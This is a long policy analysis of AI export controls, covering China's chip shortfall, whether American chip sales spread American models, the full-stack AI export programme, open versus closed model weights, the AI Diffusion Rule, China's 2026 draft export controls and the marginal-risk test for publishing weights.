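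Relaxing the controls has not reversed China's push to make its own chips. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and H200 in 2026, China restricted the imports. Its officials may have thought another ban was likely, or they may have wanted to protect Huawei's sales whatever Washington did. Either way, there is little sign that selling China more Nvidia chips now would persuade it to stop making its own.

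### How long the delay is

Part of Huawei's four-year lag would exist even without the controls, because Chinese chipmaking was already behind before 2022. But Chinese AI companies could then have bought from Nvidia instead of waiting for Huawei.

A rough calculation expresses China's chip shortage as a delay. Nvidia said that China had bought 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre products before the 2023 restrictions. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 5.2 times what Huawei makes. If the supply of computing power doubles every year, a shortage by a factor of *r* means a delay of log₂ *r* years, or 2.4 years here. If other Chinese makers, legal imports and smuggling bring China's total new supply to 2 million H100-equivalents, the factor is 2.3 and the delay is 1.2 years. Faster growth in supply would shorten both delays, and China's import limits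 account for some of the shortage.

The delay to models is harder to estimate but probably shorter, since the whole model gap is only some months and part of it would exist without controls. With the invented losses used earlier, the break-even delay was two years, so measuring the delay in chips rather than models could change whether the controls appear worthwhile. The chip measure is more relevant to concerns about how many AI agents China can run at once, and the model measure to concerns about what a single stolen or published model can do.

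Huawei's products do not yet meet the American legal test of foreign availability. The Ascend 950 is not comparable in quality to the H200, and prices have tripled, which suggests that China cannot get enough chips of either kind. Selling H200s to China therefore shortens the delay more than it would if Huawei could already fill the orders. But it does not give China the ability to make such chips, which depends on lithography and memory. If China's memory makers expand very quickly, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia's expected output in 2026.

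## Links between layers: whether chip exports spread American models

Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips for China, so most other countries that build AI data centres in the next few years will probably use American chips. Supporters of diffusion expect those countries to run American models as well. Their argument depends on coupling, which is how far adopting a product at one layer commits the buyer to products from the same supplier, usually meaning the same country, at the next. Here, the question is whether buying Nvidia's chips makes a foreign company more likely to choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic over one from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

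### How one layer can commit a buyer to the next

Coupling between two products is technical if one will not run without the other. For example, a program written for CUDA needs Nvidia's chips. This kind of coupling may work in only one direction. Owners of Nvidia's chips are not tied to any particular program, and they can run CUDA programs written by Chinese developers.

Contractual coupling comes from the terms of sale. An American company could equip a foreign data centre on condition that its owner runs only American models. The commitment lasts as long as the contract, and the seller needs a way to check that the buyer complies.

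Habit or the cost of switching can also couple the layers, because buyers who are free to switch may decide it isn't worth the trouble. But a ministry's clerks become attached to the application on their screens, and may not know whose chips it runs on.

The popularity of American models among buyers of American chips is not, by itself, evidence of coupling between the two. Suppose 60 per cent of the companies that buy American chips run American models. If 60 per cent would have run them without the chips, the coupling is zero, but if only 10 per cent would have, it is strong.

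### The market-share argument and the lesson of 5G

Three of President Trump's advisers have argued that selling chips helps to secure the rest of the stack. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) collects their statements and argues against them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote, "Winning the AI race = market share." David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned that "China is exporting Huawei chips + DeepSeek models to the Global South". He thought the United States would lose the race in much of the world unless its stack was just as easy to buy.

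On this view, countries want AI soon, will take it from whoever offers a complete, affordable system, and will then tend to keep it. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that switching costs rise over time and that the original system's assumptions about governance outlast the contract. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, wants the United States to move quickly and establish its stack abroad while China is still increasing production.

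Many countries bought their 5G mobile network equipment from Huawei. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, blames this on the American failure to put together packages that foreigners could buy. The administration does not want to repeat that mistake with AI.

AI Frontiers replies that an operator that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's 5G software, whereas AI chips are general-purpose and can run a model from any country. After the sale, the American chipmaker has no say over which model the customer chooses and earns nothing from it.

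Even in 5G, the links between layers did not extend beyond the network. People whose phones connect through Huawei masts can still use WhatsApp or Google Maps, much as China adopted TCP/IP without adopting American applications. Kratsios is probably right that a complete package with financing helps win the first contract, but 5G gives little reason to think that the first contract determines what people run on the hardware.

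### American chips, Chinese models

China provides the clearest evidence that American chips do not technically tie their users to American models. By one count cited in AI Frontiers, Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 models from 2024 on American hardware.

That count is weaker evidence about buyers elsewhere. Chinese AI companies were never going to buy chips to run a competitor's model. Lohn (2026) also told a congressional commission, in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, that American AI companies block their services in China and that the Chinese government blocks them too. Chinese customers can therefore hardly adopt those services out of habit.

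South-East Asia is a better test, since American and Chinese companies compete there. According to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026), The New York Times examined 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. It found that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with ties to China that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

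In July 2026 Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its models on Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on Chinese companies' use of computing power in South-East Asia. People in the industry told Wallstreetcn that many Chinese companies trained their models abroad and ran them at home. If so, much of the computing power they used in the region helped American companies' competitors make models but served no local customers. Its use is therefore not evidence of which models South-East Asian banks or ministries prefer.

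Customers outside China have their own reasons for choosing Chinese models. Lohn testified that even major American companies use them, because they can run an open-weight model on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. American cloud companies have helped distribute Chinese models. Amazon and Microsoft both offered DeepSeek's R1 within two weeks of its release in January 2025. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

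There seems to be no public count of the models that run in American-equipped data centres abroad, so nobody can say how common this is. The evidence rules out technical coupling between chips and models, but buyers of American chips may still lean towards American models out of habit or convenience.

The November 2026 chip rule does not ensure that exported chips will run American models either. It has already affected Southeast Asia's data centres. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. But the new control on data centres depends on who uses the computing power, not on who made the model, so a Thai bank could still run Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia chips.

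### One buyer's choice

Buying American chips can even turn a customer away from American models. In an invented example, a telecoms company in Morocco wants AI to answer its customers' questions, which will take 100 billion tokens a month (a token is a word or part of one). An American developer charges $4 per million tokens through its API, or $400,000 a month. Its model's answers are slightly better than those of the best Chinese open-weight model, and this saves the telecoms company $50,000 a month in complaints, so the net cost is $350,000 a month.

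The Chinese model is free to download, but the company needs chips and engineers to run it, and the engineers cost $100,000 a month. Renting the chips would cost $300,000, including electricity. If the company already owns a data centre with idle Nvidia chips, running them costs only $50,000 in electricity. If it could have rented those chips to someone else, it also loses $250,000 in rent by using them itself.

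| Monthly cost | No data centre | Own data centre, idle chips | Own data centre, tenants waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| American API, less the savings from better answers | $350,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Chinese model: chips, electricity and lost rent | $300,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Chinese model: engineers | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chinese model: total | $400,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
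| Cheaper choice | American API | Chinese model | American API |

The company buys the American service if it has no data centre, but if it has idle American chips in its own building, it saves $200,000 a month by running the Chinese model on them. The American model would then be worth its price only if it cut the cost of complaints by more than $250,000 a month, rather than $50,000. That is unlikely for routine questions but possible for harder work, such as writing software.

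If the company values the privacy of keeping customers' records in its own building at more than $50,000 a month, it will choose the Chinese model even if tenants are waiting to rent the chips. It may also worry about losing access to the API. In 2026 the US government used export controls to shut off access to Anthropic's latest models for 18 days, as Lawfare recounts.

The effect of a chip sale on American models depends on what the buyer would have done without it. Suppose that 60 per cent of buyers with American chips run American models, compared with 10 per cent of those with Huawei's chips and 80 per cent of those with no data centre, who have to use someone else's service. If Huawei would have supplied a fraction *p* of the buyers and the rest would have had no data centre, the share running American models would have been 10*p* + 80(1 − *p*) per cent. That share is below 60 per cent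 only when *p* is more than two-sevenths, so in this example the chip sales help American models only if Huawei would otherwise have supplied more than about 29 per cent of the buyers.

These percentages are also invented, but they show why Sacks's warning about Huawei matters so much to the argument. If Huawei can deliver, refusing to sell American chips gives it customers who will probably use Chinese models. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes the "AI in a box" packages of chips, cloud services and models that Huawei and Alibaba market. But AI Frontiers noted in the same month that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips. Huawei still makes too few chips to replace many large American orders, though it might equip small projects in countries that China wants to win over.

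Chip exports can hurt American models in another way. AI Frontiers points out that American developers are short of chips themselves, so more sales abroad can leave them with fewer for training.

### Dean Ball's remedy

Dean Ball, the main staff author of the order that created the government's AI export programme, acknowledged in November 2025 that the United States might help build data centres abroad, perhaps with subsidised loans, and then find them "used to run models from China or elsewhere".

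Ball's remedy is to bring model developers into the deals. With government support, they would work with American chipmakers and data centre operators to build infrastructure abroad and run AI services there. OpenAI already has such a programme, OpenAI for Countries, which offers local data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs.

In the Moroccan example, the American developer would run its model on the company's idle chips. The company would pay $50,000 for electricity plus the developer's fee, and save $50,000 from better answers, so its net cost would equal the fee. The American model would therefore be cheaper for the company than the Chinese one at any fee below $150,000. Such a fee is much less than the $400,000 the developer charges through its API, but the developer would no longer have to provide the chips. It would have to trust that its model weights were secure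 in a foreign building.

IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, a Washington think tank's advice to the Commerce Department, also favours services over hardware alone. It argues that cloud services are "stickier" because customers keep paying for computing, software tools and applications, while hardware-only sales leave room for Chinese software on American machines. The cost of switching could plausibly keep customers on a cloud platform, but they can still use Chinese models if the platform offers them.

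The chip deals so far do not clearly follow Ball's advice. Under the November 2026 agreement with Qatar, the U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The announcement describes rules on physical security, remote access and checking customers' identities, but mentions no condition on which models may run on the chips. American companies will operate two-thirds of the chips, which gives American developers an opportunity to have their models used there but does not guarantee it.

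### The full-stack export programme

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Companies form a consortium to offer foreign buyers everything from chips to applications, and the government helps sell the package.

The programme started slowly. The Commerce Department missed an October 2025 deadline for inviting proposals, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. The invitation finally opened on 1 April 2026. It set rules for five layers, which appear in International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026):

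| Required layer | Main rule on nationality |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, cloud services and networking | Normally at least 51 per cent American content by value |
| Data pipelines and labelling | No provider from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China |
| AI models and systems | Normally at least 51 per cent American ownership, and no Chinese models |
| Security for models and systems | No provider from a country of concern |
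| Applications, such as software for schools or hospitals | No provider from a country of concern |

An American company must lead each consortium, but the rules allow some foreign involvement. A package can include a French open-weight model, for example, if an American firm adapts, deploys and supports it. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can supply the models or the largest share of the hardware for a package in its own country. These exceptions make the packages less American and perhaps easier for foreign governments to accept.

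A consortium that the department selects may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders, but it is not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer.

Contractually, the bundle ties the layers together much less than the phrase "full-stack" suggests. The consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but a customer may buy only some of them, so a foreign government could take the chips and decline the models. The ban on Chinese models covers only what the consortium offers and doesn't stop the buyer from downloading them later.

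Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 packages on 16 November. Stan reported that applications opened on 30 November for a second phase, in which companies can seek help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

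By then the programme had a new name. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump signed the "Super Intelligence" order on 29 September. The American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program, and the office that runs it is now the National SI Center. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have followed the order unevenly. Despite its new name, the programme covers ordinary products such as customer-service chatbots.

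### Deals that would have happened anyway

Before the first applications were due, Winter-Levy and Tawil argued that the programme might mostly be credited with sales that American firms would have made anyway. Their Just Security article, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, proposes a test of additionality, meaning whether federal support changes the outcome. They point to the first project that officials promoted under the programme, a data centre in South Korea. As a close ally with a sophisticated technology industry and existing American suppliers, South Korea needed little persuading to buy American technology.

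Winter-Levy and Tawil trace the problem to the call for proposals, which names no priority countries and explains its four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words. Companies choose their own markets and describe the help they want, which favours places where they already expect to sell. Winter-Levy and Tawil would instead ask each company what is blocking a particular deal and how the government could remove the obstacle.

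One South Korean project is weak evidence about a programme that had not yet chosen any packages. Data on the wider market give their worry more support. IFP reported that in 2025 American companies accounted for more than half the value of investment in AI data centres outside the United States, without help from the programme. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 packages, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

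Federal money is also small beside what the companies spend. IFP put the combined funds of the government's two main lenders for foreign projects at about $305 billion over six years, or $51 billion a year. That money must also cover mines, power stations and the lenders' other projects. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. A government loan is unlikely to determine whether Microsoft builds in a rich country, though it might in a poor one where private lenders see too much risk.

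Faster licensing is more likely to make a difference, because the government causes the delay. Microsoft waited a long time for licences to equip its partnership with G42, and only officials could have shortened that wait. Faster licensing helps little in countries where the chips need no licence, so it matters most in places such as the Gulf, where security concerns are also greater.

Winter-Levy and Tawil accept that a better test would not make the choices easy. Deals that need government help are more likely to be bad investments. The countries where China is a serious competitor are also the ones that most want to keep their options open, and an American government label can put them off. Even without such a label, France's decision to keep its national health data on Microsoft's cloud caused years of controversy, and the government eventually switched to a domestic supplier.

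The second phase partly addresses their criticism, since a company can now ask for help with one stalled deal. But that deal may consist of chips alone, which weakens the link between layers. The Commerce Department may lose wary buyers if it insists on a full stack, but letting them choose freely may win contracts that do nothing to spread American models.

The department could at least find out which is happening. IFP suggests tracking how quickly the data centres open, how busy they are and whether customers renew their cloud contracts. Those figures would help identify failed projects, but a data centre running Chinese models could do well on all three, so the department would also have to ask operators which models their customers run.

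## Copying and recall: open and closed model weights

The Moroccan telecoms company in the earlier example could run a Chinese model on its American chips because the weights were free to download. It could also keep running the model after a dispute between governments, because nobody could take its copy back. Cheap copying and the lack of recall are separate properties. The cost of copying is the cost of making one more working copy, excluding the cost of developing the original. Recall is a supplier's power to stop people from using something they already have.

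### What a copy gives its holder

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in a little over two hours, though training it may have taken thousands of chips months. Published weights are easy to copy, like TCP/IP, and their developers have just as little power to recall them. A developer can delete the file from its website or put stricter terms on the next version, but the copies on other people's computers will keep working.

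| Item | Cost of another copy | Can the supplier withdraw it? | What the holder has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published protocol | Almost nothing | No | An agreement on format, to build products on |
| Published weights | Almost nothing | No | A finished capability, given the chips to run it |
| AI chip | Tens of thousands of dollars | Not usually, though it can refuse support and replacements | Computing power for any model |
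| Closed model behind an API | The customer gets no copy | Yes, by closing the account | Use of the model while access lasts |

Publishing model weights can help a rival much more than publishing a protocol does. Whoever downloads the weights gets a model that can write code, and perhaps find ways to break into a bank's software, without repeating the training that produced those skills. TCP/IP's designers gave foreigners little that they could not have designed themselves, as OSI's backers showed by designing an alternative. TCP/IP was valuable because everyone followed the same protocol.

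Running a model costs far more than copying it. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A government that cannot stop a published model from spreading can still restrict a rival's access to chips, which limits how much the rival can use the model.

### Whether weights have network effects

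Model weights have almost no direct network effect. Unlike a telephone, which is useless if nobody else has one, a model works equally well however many other people have downloaded it. Any network effect has to be indirect, through what other people make for a popular model.

Users can also swap models easily through a common interface such as Open Responses, but developers still have to test the new model because it may respond differently to the same instructions.

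Fine-tuned variants are probably the strongest reason developers become attached to a particular model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. People publish the results, so a popular model ends up with versions for uses such as medicine or Vietnamese. A developer in Hanoi who finds a good Vietnamese version of Alibaba's Qwen has a reason to choose Qwen, and any improvements she publishes give the next developer another reason.

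Fine-tuning might delay a company's move to a newer model by months. Consider a hypothetical company that would save $10,000 a month by switching. If it uses the old model as published, it needs to spend only $15,000 on testing, which it recovers in six weeks. If it has fine-tuned the old model, it must spend another $85,000 to repeat that work and check the results, and recovering the total takes ten months. It may sensibly skip a generation or two. But it can reuse its fine-tuning examples, which were probably the hardest part to assemble, on any later model.

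Tools and expertise do less to keep people on a particular model. Much of the popular software for running open models supports models from several developers, so engineers can switch models without changing software. They learn the quirks of one model family, but most of what they know about testing and fine-tuning applies to others.

Meta's Llama models led the field early and had thousands of fine-tuned variants, but Qwen overtook them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt et al., 2025) reported that Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, in September 2025. If weights had network effects as strong as TCP/IP's, Llama's lead should have protected it.

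Some users do stay with a model after newer ones come out. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models through one interface, and found groups of customers who kept using the first model that did their job well. This looks like ordinary reluctance to change something that works. It gives the model's developer some loyal users but gives new users no reason to choose the same model.

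### Who uses open-weight models

Chinese open models have become much more competitive since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the size of their lead depends on the measure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for about 16 per cent. Independent developers and community groups, which belong to neither country's industry, accounted for much of the rest.

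China's lead was much larger in variants, which are models fine-tuned or otherwise derived from an original. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 63 per cent of the new variants on Hugging Face in September 2025 came from Chinese originals. If variants are the main source of attachment, this is the more important figure. But it counts every variant equally, whether it is a student's experiment or a working system in a hospital.

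OpenRouter's figures measure use directly, in tokens. Chinese open models rose from about 1 per cent of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13 per cent over the year. Other open models averaged about 14 per cent, and closed models, most of them American, handled the remaining 73 per cent or so. OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers who like to compare models, so they probably switch more readily than a ministry or an insurance company.

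None of these measures shows how many organisations rely on a model. An automated system may download the same file every night, while a company that downloads it once can serve millions of people. OpenRouter has no data on models that companies run on their own machines, and being able to do this is one of the main reasons to choose an open model. The figures are from 2025, before DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out.

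Webster says Chinese companies publish their best models partly to get attention, which helps them find investors and staff. They also lack the chips to serve many users while training the next model, and publishing lets others supply the hardware. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models. Webster adds that cheap open models undercut the prices of large American companies, which may please some officials in Beijing.

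China's longer-term gain is harder to see. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese models might think better of China, or that Qwen's users might buy Alibaba's cloud services. Both are plausible, but a company that runs Qwen on its own computers pays Alibaba nothing and can switch to another model at any time. Webster also writes that American companies "keep even their trailing models closed". This is a little unfair, since OpenAI published two models in August 2025, and Google and Nvidia publish some too.

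### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States made its most ambitious attempt to control weights a week before President Biden left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could support cyber attacks and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It also cited large benefits for health, education and food supply. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the compromise was to keep the largest computing clusters and most powerful models in the United States and a few close allies, while most other trade continued.

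For chips, the rule sorted the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | About 50,000 H100s' worth per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

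The tier 2 limit had generous exceptions. A company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the national limit. A government could double its country's limit by signing an agreement with Washington. A data centre company that met strict security conditions could get a separate allowance, which would reach the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in each country by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could also build in tier 2 countries, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one tier 2 country.

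The control on weights covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 30,000 H100 chips would need a little over three months to do that much work. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the threshold at about ten times the computation used to train models such as GPT-4. BIS used computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities, which it could not easily measure.

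A British company could store such weights in a secure data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company needed a licence to receive them, which BIS would refuse by default. The rule also covered models that foreigners trained abroad on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS worried even more about evasion with weights than with chips, because anyone who has copied weights can send them anywhere instantly.

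The security conditions in the rule (BIS, 2025) show how hard it is to contain a file. An operator had to work out how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If the whole file could leak within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. A one-terabyte model could leak in that time at 63 kilobytes a second. The rule did not stop data centres from selling access to models through an API.

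Published weights were exempt, like other published information. *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that people could also build on an open model without a licence if the training they added stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could add up to 5 × 10²⁵, half the amount that brought a new closed model under control.

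BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if it had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This was an automatic test of foreign availability, without the 16-month reviews of the 1980s. If a Chinese company published the weights of a more powerful model, an American company would be free to export the weights of its less powerful closed model.

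### Whether the rule pushed countries towards open models

CSIS objected that the exemption for open weights gave tier 2 countries an "escape hatch". A company in Malaysia that trained a very large model on Nvidia's chips would come under American export law unless it published the weights. CSIS expected such countries to turn to open models and thought China could lead an alternative to the American stack.

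Developers in that position did have this incentive, but there would have been few of them. Training a model of that size in three months would take about 30,000 H100s, well over half of a tier 2 country's basic allocation. Most companies in these countries wanted to use a model, not train one from scratch, and they could still use closed American models through an API. They would not have received the weights of those models even without the rule, because closed developers rarely share them.

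The limits on chips could even have favoured closed models. A bank that runs an open model in its own building needs local chips, while a bank that uses an API can rely on chips in another country. A chip shortage in Kuala Lumpur would have made the API more attractive if the bank was willing to send its data abroad.

The rule's restrictions also cannot explain the rise of Chinese open models on OpenRouter. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The models gained most of their share after that. Low prices and better models are more likely causes.

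The objection is stronger as a claim that the rule caused resentment. Poland and India learned from it that the United States did not count them among its closest friends. The Trump administration agreed with this part of the criticism. According to Kharon, a firm that advises on sanctions and trade risk, BIS complained that the rule hurt relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Governments can resent the rule even though it never took effect, but nobody seems to have measured whether it led any country to choose open models.

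The rule stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. BIS repealed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

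The American government has kept control of closed models since the repeal, as its June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be harder. The government would have to change the exemption for published information, and developers would probably argue that publishing weights is a form of speech, as Daniel Bernstein argued about encryption code.

### China's proposed controls

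On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 involve AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The public had until 15 November to comment, but companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately.

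*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises the most detailed public explanation of the draft, which came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft covers a large model if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The American threshold for training operations is the same.

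China's draft also bases its controls on a model's training data, which the American rule did not. It would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", a legal category for information that China considers vital to national security or the economy. It would restrict the export of models of any size trained on "important data", a broader category. This is presumably because a model can reproduce parts of its training data, so exporting the model may export the data too.

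The draft would restrict exports of AI agents above a set level of ability and ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Other entries in the draft cover the design of AI chips and the fast connections inside large computing clusters.

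Most commercial use would continue as before. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not apply to technology that is already public, or to people abroad who use a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app. A bank in Jakarta could therefore keep using DeepSeek's API, or the DeepSeek weights it downloaded last year. But Alibaba would need a licence to install an unpublished, top-ten model on the bank's own servers.

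New open releases would get an automatic licence, which Yuyuan Tantian described as "immediate reporting and export". On 22 October the account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the clearance did not open a new market.

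| | American AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Chinese draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models covered | 10²⁶ operations or more | Over 10²⁶ operations, over 2 trillion parameters, or in the world's top ten |
| Test of training data | None | Yes, with a ban for "core data" |
| Use through an API | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Publishing new weights | No permission needed | Automatic licence |
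| Treatment of countries | Three tiers | No named targets |

The most important difference is that a developer could avoid the American control by publishing new weights, while the Chinese draft would require the developer to report to the government before publishing them. A government that wants to keep a model from foreigners has to act before its release, because it cannot recall the weights afterward, and the Chinese procedure would give it the opportunity to do so.

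### A closing or a reserved power

The draft could start to end China's open release of model weights. In July, Reuters reported that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Three months later, the ministries proposed controls that single out the world's top ten models, the ones foreigners most want. An automatic licence could later become discretionary without any new law.

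Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that Beijing is holding this power in reserve, letting the supply of models continue while making clear that it can stop it. The exemptions fit this reading, as does the fact that officials cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax only six days after publishing the draft. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed some of the proposals after companies raised concerns.

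Webster had argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise, but he also called for security and controllability. Chinese policy regularly demands both openness and control without specifying which takes priority. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the government already monitors the internet closely enough to trace anyone who used a model to organise protests. Cyber attacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely trigger.

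The evidence so far suggests that China is reserving the power to restrict open releases, not starting to stop them. A country that wanted to stop them would be unlikely to create an automatic licence for them. But the two readings are more like stages of one policy than separate policies, since a government reserves a power in case it needs to use it. If China did begin to restrict releases, the first sign would probably be a Chinese company offering its best model through an API and publishing the weights months later, or publishing only a smaller version.

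Beijing can withhold future models, but it cannot take back weights that foreign users have already downloaded. Those users therefore have less to fear than they would from the loss of an API, despite the anxiety Thorbecke describes that Beijing "may pull the plug" on models that many people depend on. A company denied new models could keep its present system running while it looked for another supplier, though it would fall behind at whatever pace models were improving.

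### What a release adds to the risk

The usual way to judge whether a developer should publish weights is the marginal-risk test, which estimates how much harm the release would add beyond what people can already do with other models, search engines and ordinary tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names a specific threat, then estimates how serious it is without the release and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that the release makes the threat worse and considers how easily defenders could adapt.

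Suppose criminals break into 1,000 companies a year with the tools they have now, which include older open models. With a new open model, they would break into 1,050, but defenders would use the same model to fix flaws that would have led to 30 of those break-ins. The new model's marginal risk is then 20 break-ins a year, even though criminals use AI in many more.

Whether withholding a model keeps much from attackers depends on what substitutes they can get, which is close to the test of foreign availability. An American company that withholds a model weaker than Kimi K3 denies attackers very little, because they can download Kimi K3.

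The test has a weakness when releases come in quick succession. If ten models each add 20 break-ins a year, none looks alarming alone, but together they add 200. Each release also becomes part of what is "already available" when someone judges the next. An analyst can guard against this by comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rival.

Because open weights cannot be recalled, their release needs a further margin of safety. Users will keep finding new things to do with a model for years after its developer has tested and published it. Someone may fine-tune it to remove its refusals, or write software that makes it much better at hacking. The provider of a closed model can respond by changing the model or closing accounts. Testers of an open model have to try such modifications before the release and allow for others they have not thought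 of.

Evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests that the best Chinese open models did not yet add greatly to the danger of cyber attacks by this standard. A joint American and British government analysis, which Webster cites, rated their offensive abilities as significantly behind. A well-funded intelligence agency would therefore have gained little from them. A criminal gang without access to a better model could have gained more, though its gain should be measured against the open model it was using before.

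The answer would be different for a model like Anthropic's Mythos, whose abilities alarmed Beijing and, according to AsiaOne, prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions. If a developer published weights of that quality today, attackers would gain abilities that no existing open model offers, without the monitoring of a closed service. The release would fail the test by a wide margin, and nobody could reverse it.

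If Chinese models lag in hacking ability by about as much as they do on general benchmarks, a Chinese company could have such a model within a year of the first American one. The Chinese government would then have to decide whether the automatic licence still applied. The US government has no say in that decision, but it can slow the training with chip controls and encourage the companies that already have such models to use the time to find and fix the flaws that hackers would exploit with an open one.

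## Continuing control by the supplier: cloud and API access

A developer that lets foreigners use a model over the internet, instead of publishing its weights, can cut off their access in minutes. A company that rents out chips can cut off a customer just as quickly.

Remote access to chips or to a model is a continuing service, so the supplier can also observe how customers use it and limit how much they get. This appeals to people who dislike both unrestricted sales and outright bans. The US government tried to control remote access twice in 2026, with a directive to Anthropic in June and a rule on rented chips in November.

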